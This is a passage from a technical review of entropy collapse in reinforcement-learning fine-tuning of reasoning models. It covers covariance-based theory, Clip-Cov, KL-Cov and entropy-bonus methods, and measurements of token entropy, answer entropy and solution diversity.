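Suppose a model chooses among three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.898 nats. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, and the advantage is the reward minus its expected value. If the most likely answer is right, the expected reward is 0.6 and the advantages are 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. The natural-gradient rule with a step size of 0.5 then changes the logits by 0.2, −0.3 and −0.3.

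| Right answer | New probabilities | New entropy | Actual change | Change predicted by the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest (0.6) | 0.71, 0.22, 0.07 | 0.762 | −0.136 | −0.116 |
| The second (0.3) | 0.50, 0.41, 0.08 | 0.919 | +0.021 | +0.046 |
| The rarest (0.1) | 0.56, 0.28, 0.15 | 0.969 | +0.071 | +0.070 |

The covariance gives the right direction in all three cases. Its error in the second row comes from applying a first-order formula to such a large step.

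Rewarding a right answer therefore doesn't always lower entropy, but it does on average if the model's probabilities are a reasonable guide to which answers are right. For example, if many questions have this same 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 split, and the three answers are right on 60, 30 and 10 per cent of them, the average change is −0.068.

Reinforcing even a rare right answer eventually lowers entropy, provided the model keeps sampling it. If the trainer repeats the update in the last row, entropy peaks at about 1.06 after three updates, when the right answer has a probability of 0.33. After six updates, that probability is 0.69 and entropy has fallen to 0.82, below its starting value.

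The ordinary policy gradient increases the asymmetry. It multiplies each logit change by the token's probability, so the logits of rare answers change more slowly. With the same step size, rewarding the most likely answer lowers entropy by 0.044, while rewarding the rarest raises it by only 0.012.

### Covariance during training

Cui and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with one update per batch so that clipping could not interfere. They treated each whole response as a single choice and measured the covariance between its length-adjusted log-probability and the product of its probability and advantage. The covariance was high early on, when entropy fell fastest, then settled at a lower level. It stayed positive throughout, consistent with the continuing fall in entropy. In their abstract, they call the match between covariance and entropy change exact, but the experiment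 showed only two curves of similar shape. An exact match was not to be expected, because they measured covariance over responses and entropy over tokens.

They interpreted the high early covariance as a sign that the model's confidence was well calibrated, so training could safely reinforce what the model already preferred. Covariance is closer to a measure of discrimination, since it depends on whether likelier responses are better. It also compares responses to the same question, because GRPO computes advantages within a group, whereas a confidence score has to compare different questions. A model could rank its own attempts at every problem correctly and still be as confident on the problems it fails as on the ones it solves.

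Cui and colleagues also split the training questions by difficulty and found that covariance was lower on the harder ones. The model's preferred responses to those questions were less reliably correct, so the reward pushed entropy down less. It pushes entropy down most on easy questions, where more agreement among responses does no harm.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

The usual way to preserve entropy is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. When Cui and colleagues tried this, weights of 0.001 and below had little effect, and a weight of 0.01 made entropy rise sharply. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model was no more accurate than with other methods. A penalty for distance from a reference model also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy.

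They then looked for the tokens responsible. For token $i$ in a batch of $N$ tokens, they calculated

$$c_i = \Bigl(\ln \pi(y_i) - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_j \ln \pi(y_j)\Bigr)\Bigl(A_i - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_j A_j\Bigr)$$

The covariance is the average of $c_i$ over the batch. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, this average was 0.003, but the top 2 per cent of tokens averaged 1.39 and the top 0.02 per cent averaged 5.65. Both methods act only on the very small share of tokens that contribute far more than the rest.

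Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens with $c_i$ between 1 and 5 and removes them from the update. It removes 0.02 per cent of the batch, or 200 tokens in a million. All other tokens get their normal gradient.

KL-Cov ranks the tokens by $c_i$ and takes the top 0.2 per cent for the 7B model or the top 0.02 per cent for the 32B model. These tokens stay in the update, but the trainer adds a penalty for moving their probabilities away from their values at sampling time. The penalty has no gradient until the policy has moved, so KL-Cov, like Clip-Higher but unlike Clip-Cov, needs several updates per batch to have any effect. Cui and colleagues used eight updates per batch.

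A high $c_i$ can come from a likely token in a right response or an unlikely token in a wrong one, but the second can produce much larger values when entropy is low. Suppose token entropy is 0.25 nats, which makes the average log-probability about −0.25. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so a likely token is at most 0.25 above the average. Even with the largest possible advantage in a group of eight, 2.65, its $c_i$ is only about 0.66, which is below Clip-Cov's threshold. A token with probability 0.01 is 4.4 below the average, so with an advantage of −1 its $c_i$ is 4.4. At low entropy, Clip-Cov therefore mainly keeps training from further suppressing unlikely tokens in wrong responses. The lower clipping limit raises entropy in the same way in Park and colleagues' theory.

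To compare the methods, Cui and colleagues trained models on DAPO's mathematics questions and tested them on seven benchmarks. Their scores also appear in verl, along with scripts for KL-Cov.

| Method | 7B, authors' average (%) | 7B, plain mean (%) | 32B, authors' average (%) | 32B, plain mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
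| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 41.1 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

The reported averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores. The difference matters only for the 7B model, where Clip-Cov ranks ahead of KL-Cov by the plain mean.

On the 32B model, KL-Cov scored 15.0 points higher than GRPO on AIME 2024 and 14.6 higher on AIME 2025. Clip-Higher scored 13.8 and 6.1 points higher than GRPO on the same tests. The table gives only one score per method, and Park and colleagues' repeated runs varied by more than a point on AIME 2024, so small gaps could easily be noise. The 6-point average gap between GRPO and KL-Cov at 32B is less likely to be.

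After GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times as high. KL-Cov and Clip-Cov both kept entropy more stable than Clip-Higher, whose accuracy eventually declined. In a later comparison, however, Clip-Cov's training failed. KL-Cov reached higher accuracy than GRPO at much higher entropy, so the fitted law's $b - a$ is at most a ceiling for training without entropy control. Cui and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and the entropy level their methods maintained.

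Xu and colleagues tested the two methods again on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with GRPO in its usual form and with one update per batch. Averages are over six benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@32 on AIME 2024 (%) | Pass@32 on AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 59.8 | 38.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 61.3 | 41.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 49.8 | 57.7 | 37.6 |
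| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 59.0 | 41.7 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 60.1 | 40.9 |

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov again beat standard GRPO by about 5 points. But GRPO with one update per batch came within 0.6 points of them even though its entropy collapsed, so better accuracy does not require preventing the collapse. The comparison is imperfect because the runs with one update used a higher learning rate, and Xu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks on which they compared the methods.

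The pass@32 results fit less well with the idea that token entropy preserves useful variety. On AIME 2024, the one-update run found a right answer to more problems than Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov or KL-Cov, despite its collapsed entropy. A model that gave the same answer every time would gain nothing from 32 attempts, although pass@32 does not measure agreement between answers.

### Entropy flow and entropy polarity

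The covariance is an average over all tokens in a context, but each update uses particular samples. Two studies from 2026 therefore examine the effect of individual tokens.

Xu and colleagues estimate whether each sampled token's update will raise or lower entropy, then add up the two groups separately. They call the result entropy flow. In GRPO, the entropy-lowering updates outweighed the entropy-raising ones, most strongly in the first 50 steps. Because the collapse is the net effect of both groups, a training method can change it by adjusting either one.

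Their own method, On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), tries to balance the flows. If $F^-$ is the total size of the entropy-lowering effects in a batch and $F^+$ the total of the entropy-raising ones, it computes

$$\lambda = \frac{F^- - F^+}{F^- + F^+}$$

and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by $1 + \lambda$ and the others by $1 - \lambda$. With $F^- = 3$ and $F^+ = 2$, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and both totals become 2.4. In practice the average $\lambda$ over a training run was about 0.001, which means that the two flows differed by only about 0.2 per cent. A slight imbalance, repeated over many updates, may be enough to move entropy a long way. That would help explain why Cui and colleagues could change the whole entropy curve by intervening on so few tokens. OPEFO kept entropy stable and averaged 52.4 per cent on the six benchmarks, 1.7 points above Clip-Cov.

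Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, derived a more complete formula for one sampled token. If the token has probability $p$ and advantage $A$, the change in entropy at that position is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx \eta A\,\Bigl\{-p\,(\ln p + H) + \sum_v p_v^2\,(\ln p_v + H)\Bigr\}$$

The expression after $\eta$ is the token's entropy polarity. The first term inside the braces is the effect of changing the sampled token's logit. The second term, which is never negative, arises because raising one logit pushes the others down in proportion to their probabilities, which lowers the most likely tokens the most.

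A token counts as likely when its probability is above $e^{-H}$, where the first term changes sign. This threshold is 0.41 in the three-answer example and 0.95 at a position with a 99-to-1 split. Rewarding a token with probability 0.3 raises entropy in the three-answer example, but lowers it if the other 0.7 is spread evenly over 70 tokens, because the threshold is then 0.03. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov instead compare each token's log-probability with the batch average. Xu and colleagues' estimate uses the right threshold but omits the second term, so it can misclassify tokens just above the threshold.

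For the three-answer example, the values in braces are −0.135 for the most likely answer, +0.190 for the second and +0.238 for the least likely. Weighted by the answers' probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they average exactly zero, as they would for any distribution. Sampling likely tokens more often therefore cannot cause a collapse by itself, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it makes collapse easier to trigger than to reverse. To first order, entropy drifts in one direction only if the advantage is related to the token's probability, so the covariance is still the explanation.

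Zhang and colleagues also trained models with only one kind of update. Entropy stayed steady or grew when they used only the entropy-raising updates, but the model earned less reward. When they used only the entropy-lowering updates, reward rose early and entropy fell rapidly. Among the tokens with the strongest effects, those with positive polarity were often connecting words such as "and", "that" and "first", while those with negative polarity included "find", "values" and "final". This only describes word frequencies, but it is a reason to be careful with methods that restore entropy. If much of the restored randomness is in connecting words, responses could vary more in wording while their final answers stay as uniform as before.

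### Questions the model never solves

The covariance analysis explains how training narrows the distribution on questions where the rewards differ, but not why a model's answers would become more consistent on questions it always gets wrong. If every response in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, and so is the covariance. Cui and colleagues removed such groups from training, as the DAPO team did with dynamic sampling.

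If one response in a group is right and the wrong responses share a common answer, the update makes that common answer less likely and the rare correct one more likely, which at first raises the entropy of the answers. So when reward depends only on correctness, a hard question's own updates either do nothing or begin by weakening agreement on the wrong answer.

If agreement on such questions still grows during training, the cause must be generalisation from updates on other questions, which have made the model's output distribution more concentrated. This is plausible because all questions share the same weights. When a model attempts a problem it cannot solve, it still rearranges equations and chooses between familiar methods, and training on other questions has rewarded its preferred way of doing these things. The derivation gives every context its own independent logits, so it cannot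 describe any influence of one question on another.

As an example of such a carry-over, suppose the answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are all wrong, and that training on other questions has the same effect on them as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5. The probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Expected agreement in a large sample rises from about 0.6 to 0.78, and the answer entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.594, although the leading answer has never received a higher reward than the other two. Real generalisation need not be this uniform. It could also improve the model's reasoning enough to produce the right answer, after which the question would start to contribute its own updates.

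Indirect evidence suggests that sharpening spreads beyond the training questions. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy falls during training even on prompts from outside the training domain, though more slowly than on prompts within it. The paper measures token entropy, so this result does not show that final answers became more uniform. A direct test would take a fixed set of questions for which no sample was ever correct and compare how often the sampled answers agree before and after training. The measurement before training is needed because the model may already have produced some of those wrong answers consistently.

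## The Invisible Leash measurements: token entropy and answer entropy

Token entropy can rise during training while the final answers become less varied. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured both token entropy and answer entropy in five trained models. Answer entropy fell in all five. Token entropy fell in three but rose in DAPO-32B and ProRL-1.5B, whose developers had taken special care to keep it up. It is harder to tell whether agreement between sampled answers still separates right answers from wrong ones, because the results are averages over all the questions in a benchmark.

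### Two entropies from the same responses

Wu and colleagues compared each trained model with the one it started from, which they call the reference. The reference for DAPO-32B is Qwen2.5-32B, a base model. The other references are DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had already learned to reason at length by imitating responses from DeepSeek-R1.

Each model answered every question in five mathematics benchmarks 32 times, at a temperature of 0.6. Wu and colleagues computed both entropies from these responses. With 32 samples, answer entropy can be at most 3.47 nats. The averages over the five benchmarks were:

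| Reference → trained model | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B → ProRL-1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-7B → AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B → Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-14B → AceReason-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |
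| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

For every trained model, accuracy (the share of all sampled responses that were correct) rose and answer entropy fell on every benchmark. Answer entropy fell most for DAPO-32B. An answer entropy of 1.61 nats is equivalent to an even choice among five answers, and 0.61 nats is less than the entropy of an even choice between two.

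NVIDIA's AceReason-7B and Skywork AI's Skywork-OR1-7B started from the same reference model. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy but higher answer entropy on all five benchmarks, so ranking the two models by token entropy would have given the wrong order for answer entropy every time. The gaps in answer entropy are small, between 0.01 and 0.06 nats, and there are no repeated training runs to show how much of that is noise.

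Response length explains part of the mismatch, because token entropy is an average per token. ProRL's responses averaged 6,479 tokens, against 10,422 for its reference. Multiplying length by token entropy gives roughly 3,400 nats per response for ProRL and 4,600 for the reference, so the randomness of a whole response probably fell even though the randomness per token rose. The same calculation gives about 1,600 nats for both Skywork and AceReason. But length does not explain DAPO-32B, whose responses grew from 1,426 to 4,989 tokens. Its total rose from about 260 nats to 1,450 while its answers became much more uniform.

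The way Wu and colleagues counted incomplete responses may exaggerate the fall in answer entropy for ProRL. They recorded each incomplete response as "NA" and treated NA as one more answer. If a quarter of the responses to a question hit the token limit and the rest agree, the answer entropy is 0.56 nats. It would be zero if the incomplete responses finished with the same answer as the rest. On AIME 2024, the reference model averaged 16,363 tokens, about half of the 32,768 allowed, and ProRL averaged 7,786. Some of the drop on that benchmark, from 2.15 to 1.24 nats, could therefore come from more responses reaching an answer.

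These results show that answer entropy can fall sharply even when token entropy is healthy at the end of training. This doesn't mean that Clip-Higher, which both DAPO and ProRL used, had no effect on the answers. They might have become even more uniform without it, and there is no matching run without Clip-Higher to compare.

### How varied wording can lead to one answer

The final answer $a$ is part of the response $o$, so the entropy of the whole response splits exactly into the entropy of the answer and the average entropy that remains once the answer is known:

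$$H(o) = H(a) + H(o \mid a)$$

The remaining part covers all variation that doesn't change the answer, such as phrasing, the order of steps, detours and checks. If it grows by more than $H(a)$ shrinks, the total rises. For DAPO-32B, the rough total is more than a thousand nats and the answer entropy is less than one, so almost all of the total comes from variation among responses that share an answer.

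Rewarding correctness while encouraging entropy tends to produce high token entropy with low answer entropy. Suppose a trainer adds a small bonus for the entropy of the whole response. The reward depends only on the final answer, so only randomness in the answer lowers it. With a small enough bonus, the best possible policy gives the right answer nearly every time and picks at random among all the ways of writing it, so its token entropy is high but its sampled answers almost never disagree. Clip-Higher and KL-Cov are not entropy bonuses, but they too act on tokens whether or not those tokens affect the answer.

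That policy would be ideal for problems the model can solve, but not for the rest. Token-level methods don't direct the preserved randomness to questions the model is likely to get wrong, or to the few tokens where a different choice would change the result.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, estimated how much of the entropy sits in connecting words. They split the vocabulary into scaffolding, meaning connectives such as "wait" and "thus" plus formatting, and content, meaning everything else. If $s$ is the probability that the next token is scaffolding, the entropy at that position is

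$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{\text{scaffold}} + (1-s)\,H^{\text{content}}$$

where $H_b(s)$ is the entropy of the choice between the two kinds, and the other terms measure the uncertainty within each kind. Take a position where scaffolding has probability 0.5, four connectives are equally likely, and only one content token is possible. The entropy is $0.69 + 0.5 \times 1.39 + 0 = 1.39$ nats. At another position the model is about to write a number and is evenly torn between 12 and 7. The entropy there is only 0.69 nats, though this is the choice that can change the answer.

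Scaffolding accounted for at most 3 per cent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy in older models such as GPT-2, but 26 to 41 per cent in models with extra mathematical training or distilled reasoning. The distilled model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was also ProRL's starting model.

A connective can still matter if it steers what follows. "Wait" may lead to a correction where "So" would have led straight to the answer. Papamichalis and Ruane proved that the entropy of the answer cannot exceed the sum of three terms: the entropy of the content and of the choice between content and scaffolding, a term for what past connectives reveal about later content, and the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the content is fixed. They found that in a distilled reasoning model, the connective and the next content token shared up to 0.81 nats of information, so the entropy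 of connectives cannot simply be ignored. Applying this split to ProRL and DAPO-32B before and after training would show whether the entropy they gained was in the scaffolding, but nobody has done this.

### What a fall in average answer entropy can hide

Lower answer entropy is not enough to show that a warning signal has been lost. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each, and a question counts as right if its most common answer is right. Before training, the model gets 50 right, with samples splitting 9 to 1 on those questions and 4-3-2-1 on the ones it gets wrong. Agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer, is therefore 0.9 on right answers and 0.4 on wrong ones. After training, the model gets 65 right. The table gives three possible outcomes and, for each, the number of wrong answers a system would release if it withheld every answer with agreement below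 0.7.

| | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Mean answer entropy | AUROC | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 50 right | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| After, 65 right, wrong answers still scattered | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0 |
| After, 65 right, wrong answers now agree | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 35 |
| After, 65 right, every question splits 8-1-1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 35 |

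If the wrong answers stay scattered, mean entropy falls only because there are fewer of them, and agreement between samples still separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If the wrong answers come to agree as strongly as the right ones, mean entropy falls further and agreement can no longer separate them. The size of the fall doesn't show which has happened. The model in the last row has almost the same mean entropy as the model with scattered wrong answers, yet its samples agree equally on every question. A mean entropy near ProRL's 0.66 could therefore come from a model where agreement is a perfect measure of confidence or from one where it is useless.

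Wu and colleagues' own figures contain a similar case. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, ProRL-1.5B and DAPO-32B both had an answer entropy of 0.63 nats, but ProRL-1.5B was right 64.6 per cent of the time and DAPO-32B 49.2 per cent.

For a single question, the effect of accuracy can be separated from that of the wrong answers. If a share $p$ of the samples is correct, then

$$H_{\text{ans}} = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

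where $H_{\text{wrong}}$ is the entropy among the wrong answers alone. Suppose the 4 in the 4-3-2-1 split is the right answer. The wrong ones split 3-2-1, which gives $H_{\text{wrong}} = 1.01$ and a total of 1.28. If training raises $p$ from 0.4 to 0.7 and leaves the wrong answers in the same proportions, the total falls to 0.91. No wrong answer has gained on any other.

Training barely improved some models on Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems, yet their answer entropy fell. AceReason-14B's accuracy was 47.2 per cent against 46.4 for its reference, while its answer entropy was 0.67 nats against 0.83. Skywork's entropy also fell by 0.16 nats, with an accuracy gain of 0.7 points. Extra right answers can explain little of these falls because accuracy hardly changed. Either the wrong answers became more concentrated, or the right ones were concentrated on fewer questions, with the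 model getting more questions consistently right and fewer others right by luck. A change in the number of NA responses could also have contributed. The Minerva results are therefore the best hint in these measurements that agreement on wrong answers grew, but they don't establish it.

Settling this would require comparing agreement with correctness on each question, before and after training. Questions the model got wrong both times should be analyzed separately, because the set of wrong answers changes as the model improves. Suppose the model initially got 50 questions wrong, with agreement of 0.3 on the 15 that training fixed and 0.5 on the 35 it did not. Average agreement on wrong answers would then rise from 0.44 to 0.5 even if agreement did not change on any question. Wu and colleagues' 32 responses per question would be enough for this analysis, but they averaged answer entropy over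 both right and wrong questions. A later comparison of token-selective training methods does split entropy by outcome.

### Questions lost and gained

Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. For their main comparisons, they drew between 1,024 and 8,192 responses per question and checked whether at least one was correct. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its reference model never solved, and failed on 175 that the reference model had solved at least once. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight models they tested this way, although the numbers were small for the best 7B and 14B models.

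The losses may not show up at ordinary sample sizes. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with DAPO's method scored 40.8 per cent on Minerva with one attempt per problem, compared with 36.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. With 256 attempts, the DAPO-trained model scored lower, at 55.2 per cent compared with 66.9 per cent.

The model may still be able to solve a lost question. After 8,192 failures in a row, its success rate could be as high as 1 in 2,700 (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence bound). A success that rare would hardly ever appear among ten samples, so these losses have little direct bearing on how often ten samples agree. They matter for the theory of what training does. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised version of training in which the reward multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by one factor and of every wrong response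 by another. Pass@k could then never fall. The wrong responses would also keep their proportions to each other, so $H_{\text{wrong}}$ would stay the same. Real training did lower pass@k, so it departs from the ideal in at least one respect, and there is no reason to trust the ideal's prediction about wrong answers.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that losses and gains occur at different stages of training. They build on the fact that the ordinary policy gradient changes the logits of rare tokens more slowly. For the same advantage, the logit of a token with probability 0.001 changes 600 times more slowly than that of a token with probability 0.6.

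Yao and colleagues give an example with three actions: a common one with a decent reward, a rare one with a better reward, and a common one with no reward. At first, training shifts probability from the unrewarded action to the decent one, and the rare action's probability hardly changes. They call this exploitation, and it narrows what the model can do. Once the decent action has nearly all the probability, the average reward is close to that action's reward. When the rare action is sampled, its reward is then above average and the decent action's is below, so training makes the rare action more likely and what the model can do expands again.

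This requires the rare action to earn a higher reward than the common one. With a reward of 1 for every right answer, two correct answers earn the same, and the expansion never starts. Yao and colleagues answer this by noting that other factors in the update, such as the probability ratio, give equal rewards different weights. A more convincing case is a token that commits the model to a method, because its expected reward is the method's success rate. A rare method that works 90 per cent of the time could then overtake a common one that works 60 per cent of the time, but not one that works equally often.

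Wu and colleagues' checkpoints do not show the predicted order. They trained the 1.5B DeepSeek model with DAPO for 300 steps and tested it along the way with 256 samples per question. On Minerva and AIME 2025, gains exceeded losses at some intermediate checkpoints, but losses exceeded gains by the end. On OlympiadBench, gains shrank from 13 questions at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while losses grew from 22 to 61. Three hundred steps may be too few to reach the expansion stage, but the two versions of ProRL, which were trained for much longer, don't offer much support either. The first gained 36 questions and lost 163, and the second gained 48 and lost 175.

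Yao and colleagues also tested a remedy: training only on responses with a negative advantage. Reducing the probability of a wrong response spreads that probability over all the alternatives, including rare ones. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the remedy raised entropy above the base model's, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 66.7 per cent (20 problems) with the remedy and 46.7 per cent (14 problems) for both GRPO and the base model. Because the experiment compares algorithms rather than early and late stages of one run, it supports the method more than the two-stage account.

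### Concentration at the level of meaning

Final answers are a coarse measure of variety. Three studies from 2026 instead counted different steps or different solutions, each with its own criterion for when two responses really differ.

In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had each model continue 200 partial solutions to AIME problems, 128 times each. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, then grouped the continuations by mathematical meaning. The researchers compared checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier checkpoint had already been through distillation, so the differences reflect only the reinforcement learning.

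| Change after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations in the largest group | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Semantic entropy (nats) | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Number of groups | −2.3 | −8.0 |

All six changes differ significantly from zero, but they are moderate and may include some error from the grouping, since a check of 100 of the judge's decisions found five mistakes. Saha and colleagues also measured how strongly each model preferred one ready-made continuation over another. Preferences grew stronger both between continuations with different meanings and between different wordings of the same meaning. The change was larger for meaning in three of four model families, although for Qwen3-8B the difference between the two changes was not significant.

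A maze experiment by Saha and colleagues shows why a fall in entropy is hard to judge. A move in a maze can be illegal, because it hits a wall, or legal but off the shortest path. Qwen3-8B solved 7.6 per cent of 500 mazes before reinforcement learning and 13.0 per cent after. When the researchers blocked every illegal move, the original model solved 62.6 per cent and the trained model 39.2 per cent. Training had taught the model to avoid walls, which lowers entropy and is desirable, but the results with illegal moves blocked show that it had also made the model less likely to try legal alternatives.

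In the Countdown game, the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to hit a target, using each number once. A program can list every valid solution, so Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, could calculate without a judge what share of them a model finds. They drew 320 samples per problem from two training runs, one with PPO on Qwen2.5-3B and one with GRPO on the instruction-tuned version of that model.

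| Checkpoint | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Share of valid solutions found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

Accuracy rose and variety fell in both runs. By the end of training, the PPO model found slightly more solutions than the untrained model, but the untrained model wrote fewer than 3 per cent of its answers in a valid format, so Zhou and Li measured the decline from step 50. Even on the 58 problems that the PPO model could solve at both step 50 and step 275, the share of solutions it found fell from 56 to 29 per cent, so the decline did not come only from failing harder problems.

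Most of the loss happened at the very start of the solution. Zhou and Li compared the probabilities the model assigned to valid solutions at steps 25 and 275. Log-probability dropped by an average of 4.50 nats per token up to and including the first number and operator, and by only 0.28 after that. When given an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", the model completed a valid solution of that kind 21 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when it chose its own opening. They also tested 28 openings that had led to solutions at step 50 but never appeared in a correct solution at step 275. Given these openings, the later model succeeded 53 per cent of the time, so it could still complete solutions that it had stopped starting on its own.

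If the same is true of longer problems, a few early tokens determine how much the samples differ, and a change in their entropy will barely affect an average over thousands of tokens. Zhou and Li found signs of this in six mathematics benchmarks. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. The entropy of the first calculation was 30 per cent lower in the trained 7B model and 41 per cent lower in the trained 14B model. On one GSM8K problem about baking cookies, 10 of the 7B base model's 59 correct responses worked backwards from the final number. None of the trained model's 64 correct responses did, and 53 of them set up the same equation.

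All those cookie responses give the same answer, so answer entropy does not reflect the loss of a method. That loss can still make agreement weaker evidence that the answer is correct. A mistake specific to one method is unlikely to make two different methods produce the same number, but if every sample begins with the same equation, a mistake in that equation can lead them all to the same wrong answer.

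Sampling at a higher temperature does not restore much variety. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the share of solutions the late PPO model found from 11.1 to 12.7 per cent, but lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points. Blending some of its later layers with those from step 50 raised the share to 15.2 per cent with no loss of accuracy. Training need not cause this loss of variety, however. OLMo-3 7B, an open model, went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training before reinforcement learning. Over these stages, its pass@1 rose from 45 to 61 per cent, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14 nats.

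In October 2026 d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, extended the approach to five kinds of task, including graph colouring and short Python programs, where a program can both check a solution and identify which one it is. They measured the chance that two correct responses to the same problem are different solutions. If $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that use solution $c$, this is

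$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

The measure counts only correct responses, so unlike average answer entropy, it does not automatically fall when accuracy rises. Across three training algorithms and all five tasks, it fell in 14 of 15 comparisons on Qwen2.5-3B. Commercial models' responses are already very concentrated. For 128 graphs, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a correct colouring in all eight attempts, and 95 per cent of the pairs of attempts at the same graph gave the same colouring. Without access to earlier checkpoints, it is impossible to say how much of this concentration came from reinforcement learning.

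The same formula applied to wrong responses would give the chance that two mistakes on the same question differ. A confidence score based on agreement depends on this chance, but the benchmark lacks the data to calculate it because its checker identifies only correct solutions and gives every wrong response the same failure mark.

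## The entropy-coefficient experiment: collapse and overconfidence

The models that Wu and colleagues compared came from several developers with different training recipes, so their results cannot isolate entropy's effect on confidence. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (November 2025; revised version at ACL, July 2026), Renren Jin, Pengzhi Gao and colleagues instead changed entropy directly in otherwise identical training runs. The more entropy fell in their runs, the higher the probability the model gave to its responses, including the wrong ones.

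They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DAPO's set of about 17,000 mathematics questions, using 256 questions per batch, 16 responses to each, and no penalty for moving away from a reference model. For testing, they drew 64 responses per question on five mathematics benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (programming), and IF-Eval (instruction following).

### The entropy bonus and its adaptive version

An entropy bonus adds the policy's token entropy, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$, to the objective that training maximises:

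$$J_\alpha(\theta) = J(\theta) + \alpha\, H(\pi_\theta)$$

With a positive $\alpha$, training gives up some reward to keep the next token less predictable, while a negative $\alpha$ rewards predictability directly. Jin and colleagues compared $\alpha$ values of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002.

Entropy collapsed under plain GRPO. An entropy coefficient of 0.001 lessened the collapse, 0.002 made entropy rise continuously later in training, and −0.001 made the collapse worse. Cui and colleagues had needed 0.005 to keep entropy stable in their runs, so a value that suits one setup can be far too large for another. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also describes fixed coefficients as unstable across tasks and models, and proposes an adaptive one.

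The adaptive version that Jin and colleagues used comes from He and colleagues (2025), the developers of Skywork-OR1. It applies the bonus only when entropy is below a threshold $\delta$. At training step $k$, with entropy $H_k$, the coefficient is

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \beta & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ c_k - \beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

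The bonus therefore grows while entropy stays below the threshold $\delta$. If $c_k$ starts at zero and $\beta$ is 0.0001, ten steps below the threshold raise $c_k$ to 0.001. When entropy rises back above $\delta$, the bonus switches off at once, but the stored $c_k$ shrinks by only $\beta$ per step. If entropy soon falls below $\delta$ again, the bonus resumes at nearly the same strength.

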